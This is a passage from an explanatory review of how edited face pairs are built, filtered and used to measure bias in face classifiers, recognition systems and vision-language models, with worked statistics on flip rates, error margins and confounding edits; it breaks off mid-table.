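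The layered autoencoder had an LPIPS score of 0.12 after one null edit, while the plain autoencoder and the GAN each scored about 0.28. After ten null edits, the scores were 0.24, 0.41 and 0.49 respectively. The plain autoencoder had blurred the faces, while the GAN had kept them sharp but altered the features and the background. But the GAN was the best of the three at changing sex, with an F1 score of 0.98, so a researcher who chose an editor by effectiveness alone would have picked the one that preserved the person least.

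Effectiveness scores are also only as reliable as the classifier. In the same benchmark, the F1 score for baldness fell as low as 0.02, probably because the classifier had seen too few bald people in training. Monteiro and colleagues measured this kind of error by training a classifier on digits whose colour correlated with their value. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, though the ranking of the editors barely changed.

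Melistas and colleagues left out the round trip because not every edit is reversible. If an editor removes a man's beard, the new picture no longer shows the beard's shape, so the return edit may give him a different one even if both edits were reasonable. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests another test: comparing the result of changing several attributes one by one with the result of changing them all at once. Researchers have since also applied the null edit to diffusion models, including in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) and *Causal-Adapter* (2025).

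### Filtering by human judges

An image editor with good average scores still produces some bad pictures, so someone has to check the individual pairs. Jung and colleagues had people do this for their two datasets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, starting with 720 edited pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Half the original photographs showed women and half men. Within each sex, the researchers balanced the feature the classifier would have to predict, which was blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

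Jung and colleagues had five annotators mark each pair "correct" or "incorrect", and kept the pairs that at least three marked "correct". To make the judgements consistent, the researchers wrote guidelines around ten features. In a correct pair, some of these features had changed convincingly and the rest of the face still matched the original. The researchers listed 20 candidate features with help from GPT-4o, then chose nine with help from fairness experts: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. They added make-up as the tenth because InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it.

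Only 230 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 LFW pairs (23%) remained after filtering. Some rejected edits had hardly changed the face, while others had altered features unrelated to sex, including the hair colour or smile that the classifier was supposed to predict.

Five new annotators then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.52% of the CelebA pairs and 98.61% of the LFW pairs. The annotators also judged whether blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same. On average, these attributes were unchanged in 95.98% of the CelebA pairs and 93.75% of the LFW pairs.

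The share of pairs with at least one mistake may be higher than the average error rate per feature. It would be 4% for CelebA and 6% for LFW if the mistakes on the three features all fell on the same pairs, and 12% and 19% if they all fell on different pairs. Mistakes about smiling are particularly harmful in LFW-CF because the classifier predicts smiling. When an edit removes a smile, an accurate classifier should change its prediction, but the flip rate counts the change as unfair.

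Jung and colleagues asked the second panel about only three features, because others were subjective, such as "big nose", or had already been dealt with by the first panel. They did not ask whether the person was still recognisable, or whether hair length, make-up, pose or background had changed. The second panel could see the original photographs' labels on screen as a guide, which may have encouraged agreement.

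Jung and colleagues paid annotators $18 an hour and $360 in total, which comes to 20 hours of work. If that covered both panels, the roughly 14,000 judgements took about five seconds each. That is enough time to notice a beard, but probably not a slight change in skin texture.

### Filtering by software

Human checking becomes expensive when a dataset covers many attributes. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that the annotations for Balakrishnan and colleagues' dataset cost about $6,000, compared with about $650 in model fees for their own automatic checks.

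The CounterFace dataset is designed differently from CelebA-CF. Each pair shows the same synthetic person with and without one of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses, a beard or a darker skin tone. The people belong to eight groups, made up of men and women who are East Asian, Indian, Black or white. Sex and ethnicity stay fixed within a pair, and fairness is tested by checking whether the same edit causes face recognition errors more often in some groups than in others.

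Ramesh and colleagues generated the source faces with a text-to-image model, using 150 celebrity names for each of eight groups and making six pictures per name. They applied 20 edits to each of the 900 faces in every group, which gave 144,000 candidate pairs. They edited some faces with a diffusion method and others with a GAN. For the GAN edits, they used the reconstructed face as the source, so both pictures in a pair contain the same traces of inversion.

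Programs then checked the candidates in three steps:

1. An artifact detector looked for distortions. For diffusion edits, it was a simple classifier that used image features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For GAN edits, it was a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures.
2. Another vision-language model reported whether the intended attribute was present in each face, to test correctness.
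3. To test specificity, the program compared the model's answers about the other attributes. A table of exceptions allowed for unavoidable changes, so that adding sunglasses could also change the answer for "glasses".

In all, 26,733 pairs passed the validity and correctness checks, and 11,821 of those also passed the specificity check. The drop from 144,000 overstates the number of rejections, because the program stopped once it had 75 pairs for a given attribute and group, which capped the dataset at 12,000 pairs. But the specificity check did reject 56% of the pairs that reached it, because those edits looked natural and made the intended change but also changed something else.

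Pass rates varied widely by attribute, averaging 86% for glasses and 81% for blond hair but 38% for heavy make-up. They also varied by group. Headbands passed in 89% of pairs for white men and 5% for Indian men, and face masks in 100% for Indian women and 6% for Indian men. Seven of the 160 combinations of attribute and group ended up with fewer than 75 pairs, including glasses on East Asian men, which had a pass rate of 87%. The pass rates therefore probably count only pairs that had already passed the earlier checks, since 87% of all 900 candidates would be far more than 75. If so, the editors' true failure rate is higher.

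Ramesh and colleagues did not use a face recognition model to check that both pictures show the same person, because it could remove the pairs that recognition models get wrong. Suppose a model fails to match 20 of 100 people after an edit adds a beard. If the same model filters the dataset, it removes those 20 pairs and then scores perfectly on the rest. Filtering with a different model would cause a weaker version of the same problem, since models tend to fail on some of the same faces. Ramesh and colleagues instead tuned the editors by hand until the edits preserved identity. They did use FaceNet, one of the recognition systems they later tested, to choose the six most consistent pictures for each name. This affected which source faces entered the dataset, but it did not remove edits that FaceNet failed to match.

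Ramesh and colleagues then surveyed 900 people about 1,583 pairs. The software had accepted about half of the pairs and rejected the rest. About three people judged each pair. For 95% of all the pairs, a majority said both pictures showed the same person. The respondents also listed the attributes they saw in each face, and the researchers applied the software's rules to those answers.

| Software's decision | Majority of judges agreed | At least one judge agreed |
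|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 62.63% | 84.08% |
| Rejected | 74.00% | 88.00% |

Ramesh and colleagues emphasise the 84% figure, which counts a pair as passing if just one judge in about three agreed. By majority vote, more than a third of the accepted pairs failed. Some of those failures may be judges' mistakes, since each judge answered yes or no to 18 attributes for each of two faces, and one wrong answer could make a pair fail. Someone who is right 99% of the time would get all 36 answers right only about 70% of the time.

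### Comparing pixels

Software can also measure where an edit changed the picture, without judging attributes. Chen and colleagues located the face in each of their 480 edited pictures and compared each picture with another from the same source photograph. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, which supports their claim that the edits mostly affected the face.

An average over a large area can hide a small but important change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 across 4% of the area outside the face adds only 0.02 to the average. A collar or name badge could easily fit into 4% of a picture. A null edit would show how much of the 0.022 comes from the editor redrawing the whole scene.

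Pixel differences also don't show which features changed inside the face. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o identify the race and gender in a subset of the pictures, and both matched the intended labels in 97.9% of cases. They also used a vision-language model to label each expression as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the pictures, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph, even though the editing prompt included an instruction to preserve it. This comparison would miss the same change in every version, but such a change would matter less because they compare the versions with each other.

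The researchers kept the pictures with altered expressions in the dataset. To check whether these affected the results, they repeated one test, in which models chose which of two people they would rather approach for directions, using only the versions with matching expressions. The pattern of preferences between groups was nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Repeating a test this way shows how much a flaw affects the results, which researchers cannot learn if they delete the flawed pictures before testing.

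### How filtering changes the sample

Filtering improves the overall quality of the pairs, but those that remain no longer represent the starting faces. In CelebA-CF, annotators rejected 57% of the edits that began with a woman and 80% of those that began with a man, so about two thirds of the surviving pairs turn a woman into a man. Jung and colleagues also report that most of the blond people in CelebA-CF are women. Since they began with equal numbers of blond women and blond men, the filter must have removed blond men especially often. For LFW, they report rejection rates of about 70% for both sexes, but only 144 of 632 edits survived, which is a rejection rate of 77%.

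This imbalance can change the flip rate. Suppose a classifier changes its answer for 5% of the women edited to look like men and 20% of the men edited to look like women. Its flip rate would be 12.5% in the original balanced set, but about 10% among the faces kept in CelebA-CF. A tester can correct for this by calculating the two rates separately and averaging them.

No such correction is possible for kinds of face that the editor rarely handles well, because few or none of them pass the filter. The faces that remain were easy to edit, and a classifier may treat them differently from those that were removed. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Androgynous faces may pass more often because they need only small edits, which would lower the flip rate. But the annotators also rejected edits that changed too little, which would favour more drastic edits and raise the flip rate. The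 guidelines also bias the sample towards faces that fit a conventional list of masculine and feminine features.

The same uncertainty affects a test that Ramesh and colleagues ran to justify their specificity check. They built a second dataset without the check, and the recognition systems made more errors on most combinations of attribute and group. For example, Amazon's system failed to match East Asian men with and without a thick beard in 24% of the filtered pairs and 67% of the unfiltered ones. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the unintended changes. That is plausible, but the check may also have favoured milder edits, such as smaller beards, which would be easier for the system to match.

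Automatic checks also introduce errors from the models that perform them. Ramesh and colleagues chose between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each attribute and group, usually by testing them on just ten faces. A model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of classifying all ten correctly, and picking the best of three models makes a lucky score more likely.

The models were least reliable at checking skin tone. They classified which of two faces was lighter or whether there was no significant difference, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The best model was right on all 15 test pairs of Indian men, but on only 7 of 15 pairs of East Asian women (46.7%), even with example answers in the prompt. A checker this inaccurate will reject good pairs and accept bad ones. Only 10% of the pairs meant to darken East Asian women's skin passed, and Ramesh and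 colleagues advise caution with all skin-tone results for that group.

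## How edited pairs are used to test face models

Testers compare a model's outputs across an edited pair, and the type of output depends on the model. A smile detector produces a score and a yes-or-no answer, an image-labelling service returns a list of words, and a face recognition system indicates whether two pictures show the same person. Researchers measure bias differently for each type of output, and a model that looks biased on one measure can look fair on another.

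### Flips and average changes

For a yes-or-no classifier, the simplest score is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the prediction changes. It counts changes from "no" to "yes" and from "yes" to "no" equally.

Denton and colleagues instead used the mean change in output, which is the average of f(x′) − f(x) over all pairs. Here f(x) is the classifier's score for the original picture and f(x′) is its score for the edited one, both between 0 and 1. This measure picks up shifts too small to flip a prediction, and its sign gives their direction. For yes-or-no answers, the same formula gives the net change, which is the share of pairs that go from "no" to "yes" minus the share that go from "yes" to "no".

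Because the mean change keeps the sign, opposite changes cancel. Suppose a tester runs two classifiers on the same 100 pairs:

| Classifier | "No" to "yes" | "Yes" to "no" | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10% | +10 points |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 |

Classifier B changes its answer for twice as many people as A, yet its net change is zero. B is less fair than A by the individual standard of counterfactual fairness. But A's changes show a consistent preference, while B may be unstable and change its answer after any small edit. A tester needs both the number of changed answers and the net change to tell these cases apart. Denton and colleagues also reported the changes in each direction separately.

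### How precise a flip rate is

Jung and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to detect blond hair and measured a flip rate of 10.26% on the 230 pairs in CelebA-CF, or about 24 pairs. If the pairs are a random sample, the standard error of a flip rate p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1026 × 0.8974/230) ≈ 0.020

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 3.9 percentage points, so the true flip rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. The smile classifier's flip rate was 18.06% on the 144 pairs in LFW-CF, with a margin of 6.3 points.

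Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of one point would take about 3,500 pairs. Using all 720 of the original CelebA edits would have given a margin of about 2.2 points, but bad edits would then have caused some of the flips. The formula accounts only for random variation in which pairs are sampled, not for faulty edits or a filter that favours certain faces.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. Jung and colleagues tried two ways of training a fairer classifier. Adding edited faces to the training data cut the flip rate to 4.65%, and penalising different outputs for the two faces in a pair cut it to 2.53%. The second method's drop from about 24 flips to about 6 is too large to put down to chance, but the two fairer classifiers differ by only about five pairs. Even if all five disagreements went the same way, a split that uneven would occur by chance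 one time in 16.

A lower flip rate did not guarantee group fairness either. On the original CelebA test photographs, Jung and colleagues compared how often a classifier gave each answer for men and women with the same true hair colour. The largest gap, a measure of equalized odds, was 47.1 percentage points for the ordinary classifier and 51.0 for the one with the lowest flip rate. They suggest that a classifier can ignore the facial features that the editor changes and still rely on a correlate of sex such as hair length.

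### Early audits of image classifiers

Denton and colleagues tested a smile detector that correctly classified 89.3% of CelebA photographs. As they gradually edited a generated face, the detector's score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. The score changed most for faces whose original scores were uncertain, between 0.3 and 0.7. In some examples, the prediction flipped even though the mouth looked almost the same.

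The detector also wrongly reported a smile more often on CelebA photographs of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up (19.0%) than on those without (12.3%). That comparison cannot separate the effect of make-up from those of sex or age, which is why researchers edit faces. But Denton and colleagues' make-up edits sometimes changed the hair too. They checked by eye that the smiles had not changed, and left a larger study with human judges for later.

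Joo and Kärkkäinen tested commercial image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They wanted to know whether a service would give a label such as "nurse" more often as the same face became more feminine. For each label, they took three steps:

1. Calculate the share of pictures that receive the label at each of the seven settings from feminine to masculine.
2. Divide each share by the share at the neutral middle setting, which therefore becomes 1.
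3. Fit a straight line to the seven results and report its slope.

A positive slope means the service gives the label more often to masculine faces. IBM's slope for "scientist" was 0.254. If 100 pictures received the label at the neutral setting, the line would predict about 75 at −1 (the feminine end of the range used in training) and about 125 at +1 (the masculine end).

| Service | More often on feminine faces | More often on masculine faces |
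|---|---|---|
| Google | secretary (−0.140), nurse (−0.073) | engineer (0.038) |
| Amazon | nurse (−0.031) | attorney (0.113) |
| IBM | gynecologist (−0.099), nurse (−0.046) | scientist (0.254), cardiologist (0.140) |
| Clarifai | receptionist (−0.268), secretary (−0.273) | surgeon (0.087), scientist (0.070) |

Joo and Kärkkäinen think skewed pictures on the web may explain these results. In their image searches, 86% of the people shown for "nurse" were women. The services responded less to race than to gender, and not always in the expected direction. Clarifai gave the label "beautiful" more often to faces edited to look white (0.074), but IBM gave "scientist" more often to faces edited to look Black (−0.183).

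The slope doesn't show how common a label is, because dividing by the neutral share makes a rise from 20 pictures to 30 count the same as a rise from 2,000 to 3,000. The slope can also be zero for a label that peaks in the middle of the range. Because the shares are averages over all pictures, opposite changes in different pictures cancel out.

Dash and colleagues provide a real example of such cancelling. They trained a classifier to predict CelebA's label "Attractive", which records the taste of whoever labelled the photographs. They then changed hair colour, skin tone or both in 10,000 test photographs, leaving out edits that would add a feature the photograph already showed. For comparison, they mirrored and brightened the photographs.

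| Change to the picture | Flip rate | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 44% | −0.9 points |
| Brightened | 19.2% | 50% | −0.1 points |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 59% | +1.8 points |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 94% | +15.8 points |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70% | +4.1 points |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94% | +16.4 points |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41% | −2.0 points |
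| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 74% | +7.3 points |

Brightening the picture flipped more predictions than any other change, but the flips went equally in both directions. Pale skin flipped slightly fewer, mostly towards "attractive". With hair colour held the same, pale skin added between 9 and 14 points to the net change. (Dash and colleagues' text reverses the direction for blond hair with pale skin, but their table and their overall conclusion agree that pale skin raised the rating.)

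The mirrored pictures are a useful baseline. Mirroring a face should not affect its attractiveness, yet it flipped 7.3% of predictions. Without a baseline like this, a tester cannot tell how much of a 10% flip rate comes from the sensitive attribute and how much from the classifier's instability near its threshold.

Dash and colleagues also state that a classifier with a net change of zero is counterfactually fair. That does not follow if fairness means that each person's prediction stays the same after the edit. For the brightened pictures, the net change was near zero, but the predictions for almost a fifth of people flipped.

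### Testing face recognition with generated people

Face recognition needs different scores because its input is already a pair of pictures. The system turns each face into a list of numbers, measures how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error:

- The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system fails to match.
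- The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly matches.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more true matches, which are called false non-matches. To compare systems fairly, testers set each system's threshold to produce the same false match rate, such as 0.1%, and compare false non-match rates. They can also plot the two rates against each other across all thresholds.

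Liang and colleagues tested whether race and gender themselves affect these errors. In ordinary photo collections, one group may have worse lighting or more varied poses than another, and a tester could mistake the effects of those differences for bias in the system. To avoid this, the researchers generated matched faces for every group and varied them all in the same way.

The researchers started with 1,000 random faces, called seeds, and edited each into six versions, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). One person chose the 300 seeds whose versions looked most realistic and best fitted the intended groups. An algorithm then selected 100 of these with clearly different face shapes. The six versions of each gave 600 "prototype" faces.

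Each prototype had 16 variants, four for each of head angle, lighting, age and expression. Together with the prototypes, these made 10,200 pictures. Liang and colleagues whited out everything except the head and formed 48,000 pairs:

- 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person, made by matching a prototype with its own variants. Sixteen variants of 600 prototypes would give only 9,600 pairs, so the total probably includes prototypes paired with themselves.
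- 36,000 pairs meant to show different people, made by matching a prototype with variants of three other prototypes of the same race and gender.

Because the people are invented, Liang and colleagues had nine annotators judge whether each pair of pictures showed the same person, on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". This produced 432,000 ratings. Another 123,000 ratings covered the age, expression, skin type, gender and realism of single pictures.

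Liang and colleagues combined the nine ratings for each pair by dropping the two highest and two lowest and averaging the other five. The five-point scale ran from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"), and an average of 0.3 or less counted as the same person. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would give an average of 0.25, so the pair would count as a match. The standard deviation among raters was typically about 0.3, which Liang and colleagues call good consistency, although it is more than one step on the scale.

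After removing the least realistic faces, the researchers tested three research models trained on large collections of real photographs. All three made the fewest errors on white faces and more on Black and East Asian faces. Which group had the most errors depended on the model and on which feature of the image varied. One model did much worse on Black women than on other groups when head angle varied, and all three did worst on Black men when age varied. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Changes in angle and expression caused more errors than changes in age or lighting.

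The models were also much worse at telling people apart within a group than across groups. A test in which most of the different-person pairs mix races and genders will therefore overstate how well a system avoids false matches among people who look alike.

The results are less precise than the number of pairs suggests. Each group has about 2,000 same-person pairs, but these come from only 100 prototypes, and a model tends to give the same result on pairs that share a face. If the error rate were 10%, the margin of error would be 1.3 points for 2,000 independent pairs but 5.9 points for 100. The true margin lies between the two, and it is wide enough that small differences between groups could be due to chance.

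The human labels could also introduce bias. People tend to be better at recognising members of their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. If annotators mistook two different Black women for the same person, the test would count a false non-match against a model that correctly told them apart. The annotators' ratings showed no such difference between groups, which makes this bias less likely.

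Tests on real photographs can partly check results from edited faces. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, tested five commercial services on web photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes and found lower accuracy for Asian women. Their test does not depend on generated faces, but it cannot rule out that differences in the photographs caused the gap. Knott and colleagues, who include one of Liang's co-authors, recommend using both kinds of test for now.

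### Beards, masks and sunglasses

Ramesh and colleagues used CounterFace to find which changes in appearance cause recognition systems to miss a match. They tested Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and four open-source models: AdaFace, MagFace, ArcFace and FaceNet. Testing 20 attributes in eight groups gave 160 results per system. They set the thresholds to give a false match rate of 0.1%, as a security-conscious user might.

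Amazon's system and AdaFace did best, each with no missed matches in more than 100 of the 160 combinations. But a score of zero does not rule out a low failure rate. Most combinations contain 75 pairs, and a system with a true failure rate of 4% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 75 right.

Changes at the edge of the face, such as scarves, headbands and new hair colours, had little effect on most systems, but covering part of the face caused many more failures. With face masks, AdaFace's false non-match rate ranged from 4% for Black men to 53% for East Asian women. Amazon's system handled sunglasses well for most groups but missed 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women. On most attributes, Amazon's system performed worst for East Asian women, which is consistent with what Knott and colleagues found using real photographs.

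Thick beards produced some of the largest differences between groups:

| Group | Amazon | AdaFace | MagFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian men | 24% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| East Asian women | 56% | 54% | 71% | 62% |
| Black men | 0% | 5% | 9% | 23% |
| Black women | 28% | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| White men | 3% | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| White women | 40% | 39% | 52% | 75% |
| Indian men | 4% | 1% | 5% | 29% |
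| Indian women | 19% | 17% | 23% | 51% |

The false non-match rate is higher for women than for men in every ethnic group and on every system shown. The individual figures are uncertain. For example, the percentages for East Asian women are consistent with a sample of about 52 pairs, which gives Amazon's 56% a margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points. But the gap between white men and white women is far too large to be due to chance.

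Ramesh and colleagues deliberately included bearded women to see how the systems handle faces that are rare in their training data. They conclude that the systems may rely on different parts of the face to recognise men and women. Another possibility is that a beard makes a woman's face look male to the system, which then identifies it as a different person. The edit may also change women's faces more than men's, even after filtering.

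The result for women is weak evidence of how often a recognition system fails them in practice. If one woman in 1,000 had a beard in one photograph but not in another, a 40% failure rate for those women would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate for women. The problem could still be serious for the few women affected, including some with medical conditions that cause facial hair. The result for East Asian men matters more in practice because men commonly grow beards. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few bearded East Asian men.

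Model size affected robustness more than training data did. A smaller version of AdaFace, trained on the same data, missed 23% of matches for Indian women edited to be bald, compared with 3% for the full-sized version. When the allowed false match rate was raised from 0.1% to 1%, AdaFace missed more than 10% of matches in only five combinations, so the strict threshold caused some of the measured failures.

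Every pair in CounterFace shows the same person, so testers can use it to measure missed matches but not false ones. This makes low failure rates hard to interpret. Amazon's system missed no matches for Black men with beards, masks or sunglasses. It may recognise Black men well, or it may score all Black men's faces as more alike than other people's, in which case it would also confuse different Black men more often. To tell which, a tester would need the false match rate for each group, but Ramesh and colleagues set their thresholds using random different-person pairs from all groups together.

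### Asking vision-language models about edited faces

Chen and colleagues used their 480 edited pictures to test five vision-language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The models did three tasks, and the apparent size of the bias varied greatly from task to task.

In the first task, Chen and colleagues gave a model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose who probably earned more, who was better educated, or who would be more comfortable to approach for directions. They asked each question twice with the pictures in opposite order, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same version both times. They discarded 19% of comparisons overall and 35% of those about asking for directions, mostly because the model refused to answer.

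For each pairing of groups, such as white men and Black women, they calculated how often the model chose one over the other. They then averaged the distance of these win rates from 50%. Adding 50% to that average gives the typical win rate of the preferred group:

| Model | Higher income | More education | Easier to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
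| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

A model that chose at random would score at least 56% on this measure, because each pairing uses at most 48 photographs and one group will usually come out ahead by chance. The income results are far above that. The models tended to pick men and white people as the higher earners, and rarely picked Black women. When asked whom they would approach, they tended to pick women.

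These numbers probably overstate any bias in the models' own decisions. A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, so a model that always saw a tiny difference in income would score 100%. More importantly, the prompt told the models to imitate how people might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements were stereotypes. A model could follow that instruction without using the stereotypes in other tasks.

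In the second task, the models were given one picture at a time and had to estimate the person's salary band or level of education. Chen and colleagues left DeepSeek out of most of this analysis because it kept giving the same answer. The other four models assigned higher salaries to men on average, but they differed in which gender they rated as better educated. To check whether a few photographs were responsible for these differences, the researchers repeatedly resampled the photographs and recalculated the gaps. Across the eight combinations of model and question, the 95% interval for the average gap excluded zero in one case for gender and four for race.

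Chen and colleagues put more weight on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much one group's distribution of answers differs from the overall distribution. Its intervals excluded zero in all eight combinations for both race and gender. But this is weak evidence, because the measure cannot be negative and random variation alone pushes it above zero. A better test would shuffle the group labels and check whether the real divergence was larger than the divergences computed from shuffled labels.

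The third task came closest to a real decision. Acting as a hiring manager, a model read a short biography and recommended a salary, with the edited portrait attached. Chen and colleagues combined 80 portraits with 50 biographies for each of six occupations, making 24,000 cases. They report significance tests for three models:

| Model | Race, all occupations (p-value) | Gender, all occupations (p-value) |
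|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | below 0.001 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5 | 0.055 | 0.349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.470 | 0.082 |

Across all occupations, only Llama showed a clear effect of race, and no model showed a clear effect of gender. But Gemini's recommendations varied with race for cooks, nurses and teachers. Chen and colleagues point out that effects in opposite directions can cancel when occupations are combined, as they do when opposite flips are averaged. For GPT-5, one of the 18 tests on separate occupations gave a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

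Even Llama's result may be less certain than its p-value suggests, because the tests treat each combination of photograph and biography as a separate unit. This gives 400 units per occupation from only eight photographs. If the editor happened to make one version of a photograph look older or better groomed, the same flaw would appear with all 50 biographies.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on their edited pictures with those on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary. The salary answers about Black people differed from the overall spread about five times as much on the ordinary photographs as on the edited ones, while the education answers differed about twice as much on the edited ones. The two sets show different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that uncontrolled photographs can hide a bias as well as exaggerate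 it.

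## When an edit changes more than the sensitive attribute

An edit meant to change a man's apparent sex may also add lipstick, lighten his skin or blur the background. If a model's output then changes, any of these could be the reason. The change that a tester measures has three parts:

measured change = effect of the attribute + effect of unintended changes + effect of editing artefacts

Artefacts here are the traces that a tool leaves in any picture it processes, such as smoothed skin. To make the sum exact, let x be the original photograph, x₀ its null edit, x₁ the edited version and f the model's output. Let x\* be an ideal edit, with the same traces as the null edit and no other difference from it except the attribute. Then

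f(x₁) − f(x) = [f(x\*) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₁) − f(x\*)] + [f(x₀) − f(x)]

The three brackets match the three parts in order. The equation always holds because f(x\*) and f(x₀) cancel. But a tester can calculate only the last bracket, since nobody has the ideal edit.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester edits photographs of 100 men to make them look like women, then runs a smile detector on both the original and edited photographs.

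| Pictures | Average smile score |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.50 |
| Null edits | 0.53 |
| Edited to look like women | 0.65 |

The measured change is 0.15. The null edits show that the editor's traces account for 0.03 of it, which leaves 0.12 for the attribute and the unintended changes together. Sex might account for all of the 0.12, or sex and lipstick for 0.06 each. Sex might also account for 0.20, if a side effect made smiles harder to detect and reduced the change by 0.08. More photographs would reduce the random error in the 0.12 but would not help to separate the effect of sex from the effects of the unintended changes.

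Subtraction works for average scores but not for flip rates. Suppose the null edit changes the detector's answer for 10 of the 100 men, and the full edit changes it for 10 different men. Both flip rates are 10%, so their difference is zero, yet the detector's answers to the two edits differ for 20 men. A tester who wants a flip rate without the editor's traces should compare the two edited versions directly.

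### Where the unwanted changes come from

Many unintended changes begin as correlations in the editor's training photographs. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) trained a face editor on CelebA. Its network has a layer of named features, such as "smiling" and "male", which the user switches on or off to change the face. When they changed "male", the editor removed make-up but kept the hair the same length. They explain that CelebA includes men with long hair, while make-up correlates more strongly with sex. An editor trained on other photographs might do the opposite, so two datasets made by changing sex can test different sets of features.

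Correlations can also stop an edit from happening. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a classifier detected the change in only 1.3% of attempts, compared with 75% for a competing editor. They regard this as a strength, because their editor avoids implausible pictures. But it can mislead a fairness test, because a face that hardly changes will rarely change a model's output, and the model will look fair unless someone checks that the edit worked.

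Clothing and background change most easily when a model generates the whole picture. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to draw people in 260 occupations, varying two characteristics at a time from race, gender and physical characteristics such as age or tattoos. The pictures in each set share some attention weights, which helps keep the scene constant, but not always. For "football player", the model drew American football when the caption named a white, Black or Latino person, and soccer when it named an Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern person. If a tested model gives different results for those pictures, the uniform or the ball could be the cause. In pictures of barbers, the model sometimes applied the race in the caption to the customer instead of the barber.

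Editors can also change race and skin tone without being asked. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, selected 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They gave three recent editors 20 instructions for each portrait, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two vision-language models then scored the 5,040 results.

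Between 62% and 71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor, had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The scores also indicated that apparent race changed in 14% of edits for Indian people and 1% for white people. If an editor behaves this way when asked to change someone's sex, the test will measure the combined effect of sex and lighter skin, and the error will be larger for some groups than for others.

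The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On the five-point scale for skin tone, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. In a sample of 500 pictures, the editors' average scores ranged from 3.46 to 3.64 when rated by the vision-language models and from 3.18 to 3.22 when rated by humans. The human scores indicate well under half as much lightening, although they also differed significantly by race.

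Changes in expression and age matter if the tested model responds to them. Expression changed in 12.1% of Chen and colleagues' pictures, which would be a serious flaw in a test of a smile detector. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that two gender classifiers made fewer errors on young and middle-aged adults than on other people, so if an edit also ages a face, the change in age alone could raise the error rate.

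Edits that fail to preserve a person's identity are most damaging in tests of face recognition. If the edited face no longer looks like the same person, a system that reports no match is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

Some artefacts appear only when the editor makes particular changes. The competing editor in Oueslati and colleagues' experiments often gave people glowing teeth when it added a smile. A null edit adds no smile, so it would not reveal this artefact, and the effect of the teeth would end up among the unintended changes. Sirotkin and colleagues found that their editor distorted the faces of people who were not upright and occasionally added a digital camera to the image.

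### Three gender gaps for one model

The choice of pictures can change a measured gender gap by a factor of 30. Sirotkin and colleagues measured the recall of a CLIP model, which matches pictures with captions, for each gender, meaning the share of men it identified as men and of women it identified as women. They tested it on real photographs, photographs in which they had repainted the skin, and the fully generated pictures in SocialCounterfactuals. The last column below divides the error rate for men by the error rate for women.

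| Pictures | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39% | 92.82% | 14.43 points | 3.0 |
| Repainted skin | 92.25% | 97.22% | 4.97 points | 2.8 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 99.46% | 99.92% | 0.46 points | 6.8 |

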